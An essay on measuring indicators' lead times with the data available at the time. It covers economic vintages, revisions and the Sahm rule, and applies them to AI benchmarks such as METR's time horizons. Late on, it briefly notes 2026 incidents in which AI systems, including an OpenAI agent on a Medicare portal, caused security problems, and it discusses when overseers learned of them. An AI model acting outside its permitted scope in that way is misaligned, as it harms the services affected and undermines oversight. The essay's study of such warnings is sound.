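# Measuring the lead time of AI indicators with the data available at the time

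## Lead time, and why today's data can misstate it

An indicator's lead time is the time between its warning and the event it warned of. Economists ask, for example, how many months before a recession an index turned down. People who follow artificial intelligence ask how far in advance published test scores indicated that AI systems would be able to do a certain job. The usual method is to find where the curve on the current chart passes some level and count forward to the event. This count can be wrong by years, because the current chart may contain numbers that nobody had at the time.

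Macroeconomists met this problem first and address it with real-time data analysis, which uses the figures people had when they made a decision. Croushore (2009), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, describes how US Federal Reserve officials worried in October 1992 that the economy was slipping back into recession. Their worry is hard to understand from later data, which show the economy growing 3.3 percent that year, but the figures available to them were much weaker. The same problem affects indicators. Diebold and Rudebusch, cited in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001), found that the US index of leading indicators predicted industrial production far worse in real time than on revised data.

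### An invented example

An indicator is a regularly measured quantity used to warn of a later event. The event must be defined precisely enough to have a date. A signal rule states the condition under which the indicator counts as a warning.

Suppose an institute sets every new AI model the same 100 programming problems and publishes the percentage solved, which is the indicator. The event is a certain software company's first release of an update that no human has checked, and it happens on 1 December. Under the signal rule, there is a warning once any model scores 50 or more. Model A comes out on 1 February, model B on 1 May and model C on 1 August. Testing each model takes a month, so the institute publishes a score of 38 for model A on 1 March, 47 for model B on 1 June and 56 for model C on 1 September. On 1 October it finds faulty answer keys and rescores every model. Model B's score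 rises from 47 to 52, and the other two don't change.

Today's chart shows model B above the line at 1 May, seven months before the event. A reader who followed the institute's website at the time saw 47 in June, which gave no warning, and got the first warning on 1 September, three months before the event.

Model B's score has three dates, and the chart shows one of them. The reference date is the date a value describes, here B's release on 1 May. The publication date is when a value first became available to a given reader, here 1 June. The score was last revised on 1 October. A revision is any change to a value already published for a past period or an already measured model.

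Two formulas keep the dates apart:

- **Hindsight lead** = event date − the reference date at which today's data first meet the signal rule
- **Real-time lead** = event date − readable date

The readable date is the first date on which a specified reader, applying the signal rule to the data then available to them, would have had a warning. This date can depend on the reader because the institute's own staff may know a score weeks before the public does.

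Subtracting the second formula from the first cancels the event date. The error from using today's data is therefore the readable date minus the reference date of today's crossing, and it can be calculated before anyone has agreed on which event the crossing was a warning of.

### Where the difference comes from

The gap between those two dates has three components. Publication delay is the time from the reference date of today's crossing to the date the value would have been published if the indicator had existed and kept to its usual schedule. Late invention is the additional time until a value for that model was actually published, and is zero if the indicator was already running. Revision is the remaining time from that first publication to the readable date, and can be negative.

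The table takes the invented example, in months, and then varies it twice.

| Case | Today's data meet the rule at | Readable date | Hindsight lead | Real-time lead | Publication delay | Late invention | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute revises B up, from 47 to 52 | 1 May | 1 September | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Institute revises B down, from 51 to 48 | 1 August | 1 June | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
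| Institute publishes its first scores, B's 52 among them, on 1 February of the next year | 1 May | 1 February | 7 | −2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

In the top row, the upward revision adds three months of warning that no reader had. The downward revision has the opposite effect. The public got a warning on 1 June from a score of 51, but today's chart no longer shows it, so hindsight understates the lead. The public got that six months' notice because a faulty answer key had inflated the score. Whether such a warning deserves credit depends on the indicator's accuracy, which lead time doesn't measure.

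The bottom row contains a backcast, a value computed later for a period in which the indicator was not yet published. The chart looks the same as in the top row, with seven months between crossing and event, but the real-time lead is negative because the warning came two months after the event. Slow publication can also make the real-time lead negative, even when the indicator already existed. If the first model to cross the line had come out on 20 November and the institute had published its score on 20 December, the hindsight lead would be 11 days and the real-time lead −19.

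For an indicator that did not exist yet, the "usual" publication delay is a guess based on later practice. A different guess would change how the total is divided between publication delay and late invention, but not the total itself.

### Vintages

To find a readable date, one needs the old data. Croushore and Stark used "vintage" for the information available at a particular date. Here it means the whole data series as it stood on that date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps a public archive of vintages, ALFRED, alongside FRED, its database of current economic figures. According to FRED's documentation, most people want FRED because they want the most accurate account of the past available today.

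ALFRED's standard example, in the FRED documentation, is the US unemployment rate for January 1990. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a rate of 5.3 percent on 2 February 1990 and revised it to 5.4 percent on 8 March 1996. The reference date for both figures is January 1990. If the rule for a signal is "5.4 percent or more", January 1990 meets it in the revised data. A reader in February 1990 could not have known that and would have had to wait for a later month to reach 5.4 percent.

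ALFRED can store each value as a line with four entries. ALFRED's *Download Data Help* lists them as the observation date (the reference date), the value, and the first and last dates on which that value was the latest available. The same information fits in a grid, with reference dates down the side and vintages across the top. The grid below shows US real output in billions of constant dollars, using figures from Croushore (2008), *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, an earlier version of Croushore's survey.

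| Reference date | Vintage of November 1965 | Vintage of February 1966 | Vintage of May 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 1965 | **609.1** | 613.0 | 613.0 |
| Fourth quarter 1965 | – | **621.7** | 624.4 |
| First quarter 1966 | – | – | **633.8** |

Each column shows the data available on one date. The February 1966 column ends with 613.0 and 621.7 and has no figure for 1966. Each row follows one quarter through its revisions. The figure for the third quarter of 1965 was first published as 609.1 and revised to 613.0 three months later. The bold diagonal holds the first releases. *Real-Time Historical Dataset Enhances Accuracy of Economic Analyses* (Fernandez, Koenig and Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, 2012) points out that ordinary research uses only the last column.

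The first releases along the diagonal are mostly enough for a signal rule that sets a threshold on the newest value, but with a rule about growth they can produce a warning that nobody would have seen at the time. Going from 609.1 to 621.7 along the diagonal gives quarterly growth of 2.1 percent. But by the time 621.7 appeared, the earlier figure had been revised to 613.0, so a reader in February 1966 would have calculated 1.4 percent, and a reader in May, using 624.4, about 1.9 percent. A rule of "warn above 2 percent" would therefore give a warning on the diagonal but in none of the three columns. This matters for AI because much of the argument about it concerns whether progress has sped up, which is a claim about growth.

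Revisions can also turn a reported loss into a gain, or the reverse. The first release of US employment for September 2017, a month of two hurricanes, showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, while the second and third releases showed gains of up to 38,000, according to The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* A rule of "warn when employment falls" would have triggered a warning in October, and the November revision would have cancelled it. Such a reversal can take years. The change in employment for January 2008 first became positive in the vintage of 4 February 2011, according to another FRED Blog post.

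Comparing the first release with the latest figure is also not enough, because it can miss large revisions in between. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) tracks US output growth for the first quarter of 1977 through 93 vintages. The figure was 5.2 percent at first and 5.0 percent in May 2000, but it rose as high as 9.6 percent in between. A rule with a threshold of 7 percent would not be met in the first or last vintage, yet it would have been met for more than eight years, from August 1977 until the February 1986 vintage.

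### Benchmarks and time horizons

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, such as the institute's 100 programming problems, used to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence when it is released. Charts of AI progress typically plot frontier models' scores by reference date, which is the model's release date.

A benchmark saturates when the best models get close to full marks and the score no longer distinguishes them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, complain that this happens ever more quickly and that designers often pick tasks because current models fail them. Older models score zero on a benchmark hard enough for this year's models. Anyone who wants a series covering several years therefore has to combine benchmarks or construct a new measure afterwards, and both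 can introduce the errors described above.

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, constructed a new measure, the task time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model has an even chance of success. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, lasting from a second to 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a human about 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a certain tool for testing financial trades takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length (for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate). Each model then tried each task about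 eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, by a formula that METR (2026) spells out:

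$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With *h* at 60 minutes and *β* at 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so a signal rule has to specify which of the two it uses.

The name misleads people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for two hours; AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than humans do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It also says little about work outside software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where most of the tasks come from. And the estimates are noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points to METR's value of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, which had a confidence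 interval from 5 hours to 66. (Noise is a separate problem from revision: a value can stay unchanged for ever and still be far off.)

All three components of the difference appear in this indicator. METR plots each horizon at the date when the developer first announced the model, but measuring it typically takes at least one to two weeks, the result often appears later than that, and for some models no result ever appears. Revision occurs because *h* depends on the tasks, the human times and the fitting method. In early 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and updated some of the human times, then corrected a mistake in the fitting. The measure is still changing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents a new round of METR's results. The updated chart draws on much longer and more open-ended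 tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

Late invention is the largest of the three for older models. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, but the chart begins in 2019. To fill in the early years, Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 very short tasks that could measure models from before 2023. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so they tested a substitute that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date. Lee gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. On those figures, GPT-4 would have triggered a "warn at one minute" rule on its release, but the public could not have seen this before March 2025. For any event in 2024, the chart would therefore show a positive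 lead even though the real-time lead was negative.

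## What economists found when they tested indicators on the data of the day

Economists have decades of vintages, so they can measure how much hindsight flatters an indicator. They have argued longest about the US composite index of leading indicators, which combines about ten monthly series that tend to turn before the rest of the economy does. Employers cut hours before they cut staff, for instance, so factory hours are in the index, along with new orders, building permits, stock prices and first claims for unemployment insurance. Its record looks superb on revised data. McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz (2003), in *A More Timely and Useful Index of Leading Indicators*, put its average lead before US recessions since 1959 at 11 months, with a range of 6 to 21. (The index also fell three times when no recession followed.)

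### The leading index in real time

Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, asked whether the index would have helped forecasters at the time. Earlier researchers had relied on two easier tests. In an in-sample test, the researcher fits a forecasting equation to the whole period and measures its errors over that same period, so the equation already reflects the outcomes it is meant to forecast. In an out-of-sample test, the researcher fits the equation to data up to a given date, such as 1975, forecasts the following months, then adds a month of data and repeats. The equation no longer uses later months, but the figures for earlier months are still today's revised ones. A real-time test repeats this procedure with the data vintage that existed on each forecast date.

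In *Data Vintages and Measuring Forecast Model Performance*, Robertson and Tallman (1998) list four conditions for a real-time test, taken from the economists Ray Fair and Robert Shiller. The forecaster may not use actual future values of any variable, may estimate the equation's coefficients only on data up to the forecast date, may use only those data to choose the equation's form, and must use the vintage of the data available on that date. Robertson and Tallman found that nearly everyone, including Fair and Shiller, broke the last condition.

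Diebold and Rudebusch collected the vintages of the index from December 1968 to 1988. Each one starts in January 1959, and the December 1968 vintage stops at October because of the publication delay. They tried to forecast industrial production, the output of factories, mines and utilities. In its simplest form the test uses an equation like this:

$$y_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,L_{t-i} + e_t$$

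Here *y* is industrial production, *L* is the leading index and *e* is the error. The benchmark is the same equation without the *L* terms, which forecasts production from its own past alone. The index is useful if adding the *L* terms makes the forecast errors smaller. Adding them did reduce the errors with the revised index, but with the provisional figures Diebold and Rudebusch found a "substantial deterioration". Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, summarise the outcome more bluntly, saying that the index's usefulness vanished completely and that in many cases the benchmark did best.

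McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) defended the index in a later paper, *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*. They forecast the same years, 1968 to 1988, with their own equations and a broader measure of the economy. Their benchmark, without the index, had a mean squared error of 10.935 (in units of one hundred-thousandth). Adding the revised index cut the error by 37 percent, to 6.884, while adding the index as published at the time cut it by 8 percent, to 10.106. (The paper's text gives the first reduction as 31 percent, apparently because of a wrong digit in the benchmark.) About four fifths of the improvement from the revised index therefore came from information that nobody had at the time.

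### Components chosen afterwards

Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that revised figures were only part of the problem. The producers of the index had also changed its components and their weights several times in light of past recessions. The revised index therefore contains components that the producers chose after seeing which series had turned down before those recessions. For example, they added the real money supply in a 1973–75 review, as evidence accumulated that it had been a good leading indicator of recessions.

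Changing the list of series in the index can have a large effect on its lead time. In 1996 the Conference Board, a private research organisation that had taken over the index from the US government, removed a series on materials prices and added the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. McGuckin and Ozyildirim report that the new list eliminated two false signals but also shortened the average lead before the six recessions since 1959 from 12 months to 9.

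McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who worked at the Conference Board, reject the idea that anyone tuned the index to fit history. They say its producers changed components because an agency stopped publishing a series, a better series became available, or policy had changed. But they concede that they can't rule out selection bias. This bias can arise even if nobody deliberately fits the index to past data. The Conference Board's staff looked at turning points and false signals when they reviewed the 1996 list, which tends to produce a list that gets past recessions right.

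### The replies

McGuckin and colleagues dealt with the problem by using the 1996 list of components throughout. They found the data that were available for each component in each month from January 1989 and rebuilt 165 vintages of the index. They then forecast the coincident index, which combines employment, income, sales and industrial production and moves with the business cycle. Adding the real-time leading index reduced the average squared error by 6 to 9 percent, depending on how far ahead they forecast, compared with 8 to 15 percent for the revised index.

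That gain was measured on real-time data, but with the 1996 list of components, which nobody had in 1989. McGuckin and Ozyildirim admit that a fixed-composition index is "a reconstruction of history", and they also tested the index as published, with all its changes of composition, in 407 vintages up to 2002. It still reduced the forecast error in 33 of 36 equations, by 8 percent on average. When they applied Diebold and Rudebusch's equations to the longer period, they could reproduce the earlier negative result. They concluded that the disagreement came from the equations and the variable being forecast. Diebold and Rudebusch had forecast the monthly level of industrial production and its month-to-month change, while McGuckin and Ozyildirim forecast growth in the coincident index over spans of up to nine months.

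They ran one more comparison, which I find the most informative part of the dispute for anyone who has to deal with changing instruments.

They calculated the index with both the 1989 list and the 1996 list. For forecasts of 1989 to 1996, the two lists did about equally well in real time, reducing the error by 16 and 17 percent. When they extended the forecasts to 2002, the 1996 list still reduced the error by 12 percent, but the 1989 list made it slightly larger than the benchmark's. This supports their view that the change did more than improve the fit to past data, since the advantage appeared only after the producers had chosen the new list. The index based on the 1989 list had a good real-time record but stopped working within a few years.

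Using data vintages from 1989 to 2009, Heij and colleagues found that the leading index reduced squared errors in real-time forecasts of industrial production by 10 to 15 percent. Diebold and Rudebusch had found no benefit for such forecasts. Heij and colleagues also found that the leading index did not improve forecasts of the coincident index, contrary to what McGuckin and colleagues had reported.

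Heij and colleagues have two objections to the positive result. The first is that the period being forecast overlaps with the past. If the target is growth over nine months and the forecast is for one month ahead, eight of the nine months have already happened. They forecast only growth that still lay ahead. Their second objection is that McGuckin and colleagues used provisional data for the leading index but revised data for the target's own past values. McGuckin and colleagues had acknowledged this and argued that it worked against them, because it gave the benchmark better data than the index. That argument seems right, and it also applies to Diebold and Rudebusch, who did the same thing. The overlap is therefore the more plausible reason for the positive result.

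| Study | Forecast period | Target | Target's own past values | Real-time value of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold and Rudebusch | 1968–1988 | Industrial production, level and monthly change | Revised | None |
| McGuckin and colleagues | 1989–2002 | Coincident index, growth over spans that mostly overlap the past | Revised | Errors 6–9% smaller |
| McGuckin and Ozyildirim | 1968–2002 | Same as McGuckin and colleagues | Revised | Errors 8% smaller |
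| Heij and colleagues | 1989–2009 | Industrial production, future growth only | Provisional | Errors 10–15% smaller |
| Heij and colleagues | 1989–2009 | Coincident index, future growth only | Provisional | None |

No study varies these choices one at a time, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. In all the studies, though, revised data make the index look better than it was.

Publication delay also matters. Until 2001, the index that came out in early March covered January, because three of its ten components arrived late. The Conference Board then began estimating those three, which let it publish February's index in the third week of March. McGuckin and colleagues used both versions to forecast the same calendar month, one month ahead. The faster index beat the benchmark by 6 percent, while the slower one did 23 percent worse than the benchmark, even after they had extrapolated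 it by a month.

### When vintages matter

Researchers can now run such tests without collecting the data themselves, thanks to the data set that Croushore and Stark built at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It holds one vintage per quarter starting in November 1965, dated the 15th of the quarter's middle month, and most series go back to 1947. Student interns and research assistants typed much of it in from old printed reports. These reports often lacked exact release dates, so in doubtful cases Croushore and Stark left a figure out until they were sure the public had it. To catch typing errors, they checked that components added up to totals and plotted the series to look for odd values.

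In one of their examples, revisions lowered the growth of US business investment in the first half of the 1990s from 5.7 percent a year in the 1995 vintage of the data to 2.7 percent in the 1999 vintage. Much of the difference came from a new method of adjusting for prices, which had a particularly large effect on the figures for computers.

Revisions of this size don't always spoil forecasts. Croushore and Stark forecast output growth from its own past, once with real-time data and once with the data of August 1999, and judged both sets of forecasts against the 1999 figures. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with real-time data and 2.40 with revised data, so the revised data gave no advantage. But the two sets of forecasts differed considerably in some periods, such as 1976, and an average over three decades hides these differences. A lead time depends on what the data looked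 like around one date, so revisions can still change when an indicator appears to have first crossed a threshold, even if they barely affect the average forecast error.

### News and noise

Whether a first figure deserves trust depends on why it later changes. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise*, distinguished two cases. Let *p* be the first published value and *f* the final one. A revision is news if the first value was the best possible estimate from the information available, and the revision adds information that nobody could have predicted:

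$$f = p + v, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v,p)=0$$

A revision removes noise if the first value was the final value plus a measurement error:

$$p = f + u, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(u,f)=0$$

Each case has its own regression test, with the revision on the left:

$$f-p = \alpha_1 + \beta_1\,p + e_1 \qquad \text{(news: } \alpha_1=\beta_1=0)$$

$$f-p = \alpha_2 + \beta_2\,f + e_2 \qquad \text{(noise: } \alpha_2=\beta_2=0)$$

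If revisions are news, the first value doesn't help to predict them. If they remove noise, it does, and the slope is

$$\beta_1 = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

Suppose the final values have a variance of 9 and the measurement error a variance of 3. The slope is then −0.25. A first value four points above the mean will be revised down by one point on average, so a sensible reader would discount it in advance.

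The distinction between noise and news matters for signal rules with a high threshold. Noise makes first values more spread out than final ones, so they tend to cross the threshold too often and give warnings that later disappear. With news, first values are less spread out than final ones, and real-time warnings tend to be missing or late. Subtracting the same correction from every lead time would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

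Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that revisions to US output growth were mostly news. Two years earlier, with David Runkle, they had found that first figures for the money supply behaved more like noisy measurements. According to Croushore and Stark, later researchers found that revisions were partly predictable, which they could not be if they were pure news. Some revisions fit neither description. In October 1999 the US government began to count software bought by businesses as investment, having previously counted it as an office expense. This changed the definition of output, so a forecaster who used the old definition in 1985 had not made a mistake.

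### Trends at the end of the data

An indicator's past values can also change when the underlying data are not revised. Central banks watch the output gap, the difference between the economy's output and its trend, as a warning of inflation. The trend is an estimate, and each new observation changes it, including for earlier years.

An invented example shows the effect. Output in four successive years is 100, 102, 104 and 109. The best-fitting straight line has a value of 108.1 in year four, so output is 0.9 above trend and the economy seems to be overheating. In the next two years output is 114 and 119. The line through all six points has a value of 109.9 in year four, so output that year was 0.9 below trend. The gap changed sign, although the figure of 109 was never revised, because the later data showed that year four was the start of faster growth rather than an unusually good year.

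Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much this matters for the United States. They compared three estimates of the gap for each quarter. The real-time estimate uses the vintage of the day. The quasi-real estimate uses revised data but stops at the same quarter. The final estimate uses revised data for the whole period. The total revision then splits into two parts:

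$$\text{final}-\text{real-time} = \underbrace{(\text{quasi-real}-\text{real-time})}_{\text{revised data}} + \underbrace{(\text{final}-\text{quasi-real})}_{\text{later observations}}$$

Revisions to the output gap were about as large as the gap itself and lasted a long time. They came mostly from later observations changing the estimated trend, and less from revisions to the data. Methods that also used inflation to estimate the trend were no more reliable. A rule that warns when output is above trend would therefore have had this problem even if the first release of the data had been perfect.

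### Recessions that nobody has dated yet

The date of a recession is also known only after a delay, although the discussion so far has treated the event date as fixed and only the indicator as changing. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides in which month the economy peaked and a recession began, and when it reached its trough.

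| Peak | Announced | Delay in months | Trough | Announced | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
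| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |

The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced them. Someone who judged an indicator in the summer of 2008 might have counted its warning as a false alarm, because the committee had not yet announced a recession. The severity of a recession is even less settled than its date. According to Croushore and Stark, output in the 1990–91 recession fell at an average rate of 1.0 percent in the November 1991 vintage of the data, 2.8 percent in the August 1992 vintage and 1.8 percent in the November 1999 vintage. A "recession in which output falls at a rate of more than 2 percent" would therefore have occurred only in the August 1992 vintage.

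Because the NBER takes so long, economists use faster rules to recognise a recession that has already begun. Claudia Sahm, an American economist, proposed one in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It compares the three-month average of the unemployment rate, *ū*, with its lowest value in the previous twelve months:

$$S_t = \bar u_t - \min(\bar u_{t-1},\dots,\bar u_{t-12})$$

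The rule signals when *S* reaches 0.5 percentage points. On revised data, this happens in February 2008. The unemployment rates for December, January and February are 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9 percent, which average 4.97. The lowest average of the previous year is 4.43, so *S* is 0.53. In March 2008, the published rates for the same months were 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 percent and the lowest average was 4.47, so *S* was 0.43 and the rule gave no signal. On the data available at the time, *S* reached 0.5 only with April's figure, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on 2 May.

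Measured from the peak in December 2007, the rule's hindsight lead is −2 months and its real-time lead is −5 months. Revisions of a tenth of a point moved the crossing by two months, and publication delay added the third month of the difference. The real-time signal still came seven months before the NBER announced the recession, so the rule looks late if the event is the start of the recession and early if it is the announcement.

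Even the −5 is too favorable to the rule, because nobody had the rule in 2008. Sahm chose the threshold of 0.5 after seeing the earlier recessions, which violates Fair and Shiller's condition about choosing the form of the equation. Using old vintages of the data doesn't remove that advantage. The first two signals after she published the rule came in 2020 and 2024, and only the 2020 signal accompanied a recession.

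### What carries over to AI

AI indicators also have the problem of changing instruments. Enlarging METR's task suite is similar to what the Conference Board did in 1996, and can change the lead for the same reason. It helps to calculate the lead once with the indicator as published and once with today's version applied to the old models. The end-of-sample problem is probably worse for AI indicators, because a trend through a dozen frontier models moves more with each new point than a trend through decades of quarterly output. An archive of vintages shows what the trend looked like at the time but can't make it more reliable.

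Most of the statistical tests don't work for AI indicators because there is too little data. McGuckin and Ozyildirim had 407 monthly vintages, whereas METR has published time horizons only since March 2025. A regression on a handful of revised values would have little chance of distinguishing news from noise. Economists have only a few recessions to study, but an AI system does a certain job for the first time only once, so there is only one lead time to measure, and a single well-timed warning may be luck.

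AI scores are released irregularly, so if no published score has crossed a threshold, the reason may be that nobody has tested the newest model. Monthly statistics such as the unemployment rate don't have this problem, because the latest release shows whether a rule had been met as of a few weeks earlier. The delay before an AI score is published also differs from model to model, so the average delay is a poor guide to when a particular signal could first be read.

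Economists also have the NBER, whose committee dates recessions without regard to how the dates affect any indicator's measured lead time. AI has no such committee, and the person who calculates an indicator's lead time usually also chooses the event it is meant to predict.

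## Fixing the event, the signal rule and the reader in advance

An analyst who already knows when an event happened can give almost any indicator a long lead time by choosing a convenient signal rule. Writing down the event, the rule and the reader before opening the data protects against this.

Suppose an institute gives the best AI system on the market 100 new accounting jobs on the first of every month. The same day, it publishes the percentage the system completed, and it never revises a score. The event is a certain accountancy firm filing a tax return that no human has checked, which happens on 1 December.

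| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 22 | 31 | 28 | 41 | 36 | 44 | 52 | 49 | 57 | 63 | 66 |

The jobs differ from month to month, so luck affects the score. The 95% confidence interval extends about ten points either way.

An analyst could have written this note in January:

- The event is the firm's first unchecked tax return, and the tax authority's receipt gives its date.
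- The threshold is a score of 50.
- One score is enough, and the next month's doesn't have to confirm it.
- The score itself must reach 50. The lower end of its confidence interval need not.
- A warning is a false alarm if the event doesn't follow within six months.
- The reader is the public.

Under this note, the warning comes on 1 July, five months before the event. The institute publishes at once and never revises, so the hindsight lead and the real-time lead are equal. Any other lead must come from a different rule. The table gives the lead in months for twelve such rules.

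| Threshold | One score | Two scores in a row | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 40 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | no warning |

### Choosing the threshold after the event

An analyst who opens the data in December can see that the score jumped to 31 in February. The analyst can then easily justify a threshold of 30, for example by arguing that a system that does a third of the work is worth reorganising an office around. That choice doubles the lead from five months to ten.

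Let *t(c)* be the date on which the score first reaches a threshold *c*, and *L(c)* the resulting lead. A score can't reach 50 without also having reached 30, so a lower threshold never gives a later warning:

$$c' < c \;\Rightarrow\; t(c') \le t(c) \;\Rightarrow\; L(c') \ge L(c)$$

A rising indicator passes lower thresholds earlier, so an analyst who tries several thresholds and reports the longest lead will always end up with the lowest one that readers will accept. That lead is weak evidence about the indicator. If the number of parking permits at the firm also rose over the year, the analyst could find a lead there too by choosing a threshold that it passed in February.

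Economists can tell when a threshold is too low, because unemployment rises and falls. If Sahm had set hers at 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.5, her rule would have signalled recessions that never came. AI scores mostly rise, and the event happens once, so a threshold that is too low won't show up as an error unless the analyst has defined what counts as a false alarm.

With the six-month limit, the threshold of 30 produces two false alarms and no correct warning, on the same data where it had a ten-month lead. Its February warning expires on 1 August. The score dips to 28 in March and passes 30 again in April, and that second warning expires on 1 October. The limit has to be in the note as well, since extending it to a year would make both warnings correct.

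### The other choices

Requiring two scores in a row to reach the threshold protects against a lucky month, but it shortens the notice by three months when the threshold is 50. This doesn't work when the indicator is the best score so far, because that score can't fall unless somebody revises it. For such an indicator, it makes more sense to require that a second developer's model, or a second evaluator's test, also reach the threshold.

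The confidence interval matters most for noisy measures. METR's 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 would meet a rule of "warn at eight hours", but the lower end of its interval, at 5 hours, would not. A rule that uses the lower end is cautious, but its timing depends on how much testing the evaluator does. If the institute used 400 jobs a month instead of 100, the margin would shrink to about five points, and the lower end would reach 50 in September instead of October, so the same AI systems would trigger the warning a month earlier.

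The event's date needs to come from a source that is independent of the indicator. If the indicator is METR's time horizon and the event is "AI can do a day's work", dating the event from METR's chart as well would make the "lead" just the time the curve took to rise from one value to another. The note should also specify what to do if the source gives only a month or later revises what it reported.

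Anyone who writes such a note after the event already knows what happened, and people are poor at setting aside what they know. Reporting the lead time under every rule considered, as in the table above, partly remedies this. So does using a threshold published before the event, although people can still disagree about whether it was reached, as they did over Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

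### Four readers

Calling a warning "knowable" only makes sense if we specify who could have known it. For AI there are at least four kinds of reader. The laboratory that builds a system has its internal test results and logs. An outside evaluator may get some of these early, under an agreement about what it can publish. A government learns what companies report to it, and the public learns what somebody chooses to publish. Each reader therefore has its own readable date and its own real-time lead.

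Security incidents show how far apart these dates can be. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had incidents involving their own AI systems. OpenAI's concerned the online portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and Anthropic's happened during tests. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date, because a company must know about an incident by the time it announces it, and anyone can read the announcement from then on. A dash means the date is unknown.

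| Incident | Occurred | Laboratory | Evaluator | US government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | August (44–74 days later) | – | 10 September (84 days) | – |
| Anthropic, test incidents | From April | by 30 July | by 30 July | by 30 July | 30 July (91–120 days after the first) |
| Google | May | by about 19 September | by about 19 September | by about 19 September | about 19 September (111–141 days) |

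The government heard about the Medicare incident between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did, and OpenAI took at least six weeks to find out. If its logs contained traces of the incident on 18 June, a sufficiently diligent employee could have known that day. When the laboratory is the reader, the note therefore has to specify whether the readable date is the day the record existed or the day somebody noticed it. The day the record existed is the better choice for asking what the company could have prevented, but asking what its managers were hiding or ignoring requires the day somebody noticed it.

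The public may also learn of incidents in a different order from the one in which they occurred. Take the rule "warn when a third developer has had such an incident". By date of occurrence, Anthropic comes first, then Google, and OpenAI completes the three on 18 June. The public heard of Anthropic's incidents on 30 July. It knew of a different OpenAI incident by 26 August at the latest, the date that METR's *Featured Research* gives for an investigation of it. The third developer, for the public, was Google, around 19 September. A list compiled today would put the crossing 93 days too early, and would attribute it to the wrong company. (Anyone who thinks that incidents during tests shouldn't count would get a different answer again, so that belongs in the note too.)

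Evaluators with early access can be months ahead of the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window closed on 16 March, and METR published the report 64 days later, on 19 May. During such a gap, the evaluator may have a warning that it isn't free to share, so others may get less lead time than the evaluator does.

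### What METR could check at Anthropic

The best-documented case of different readers looking at the same quantity concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November.

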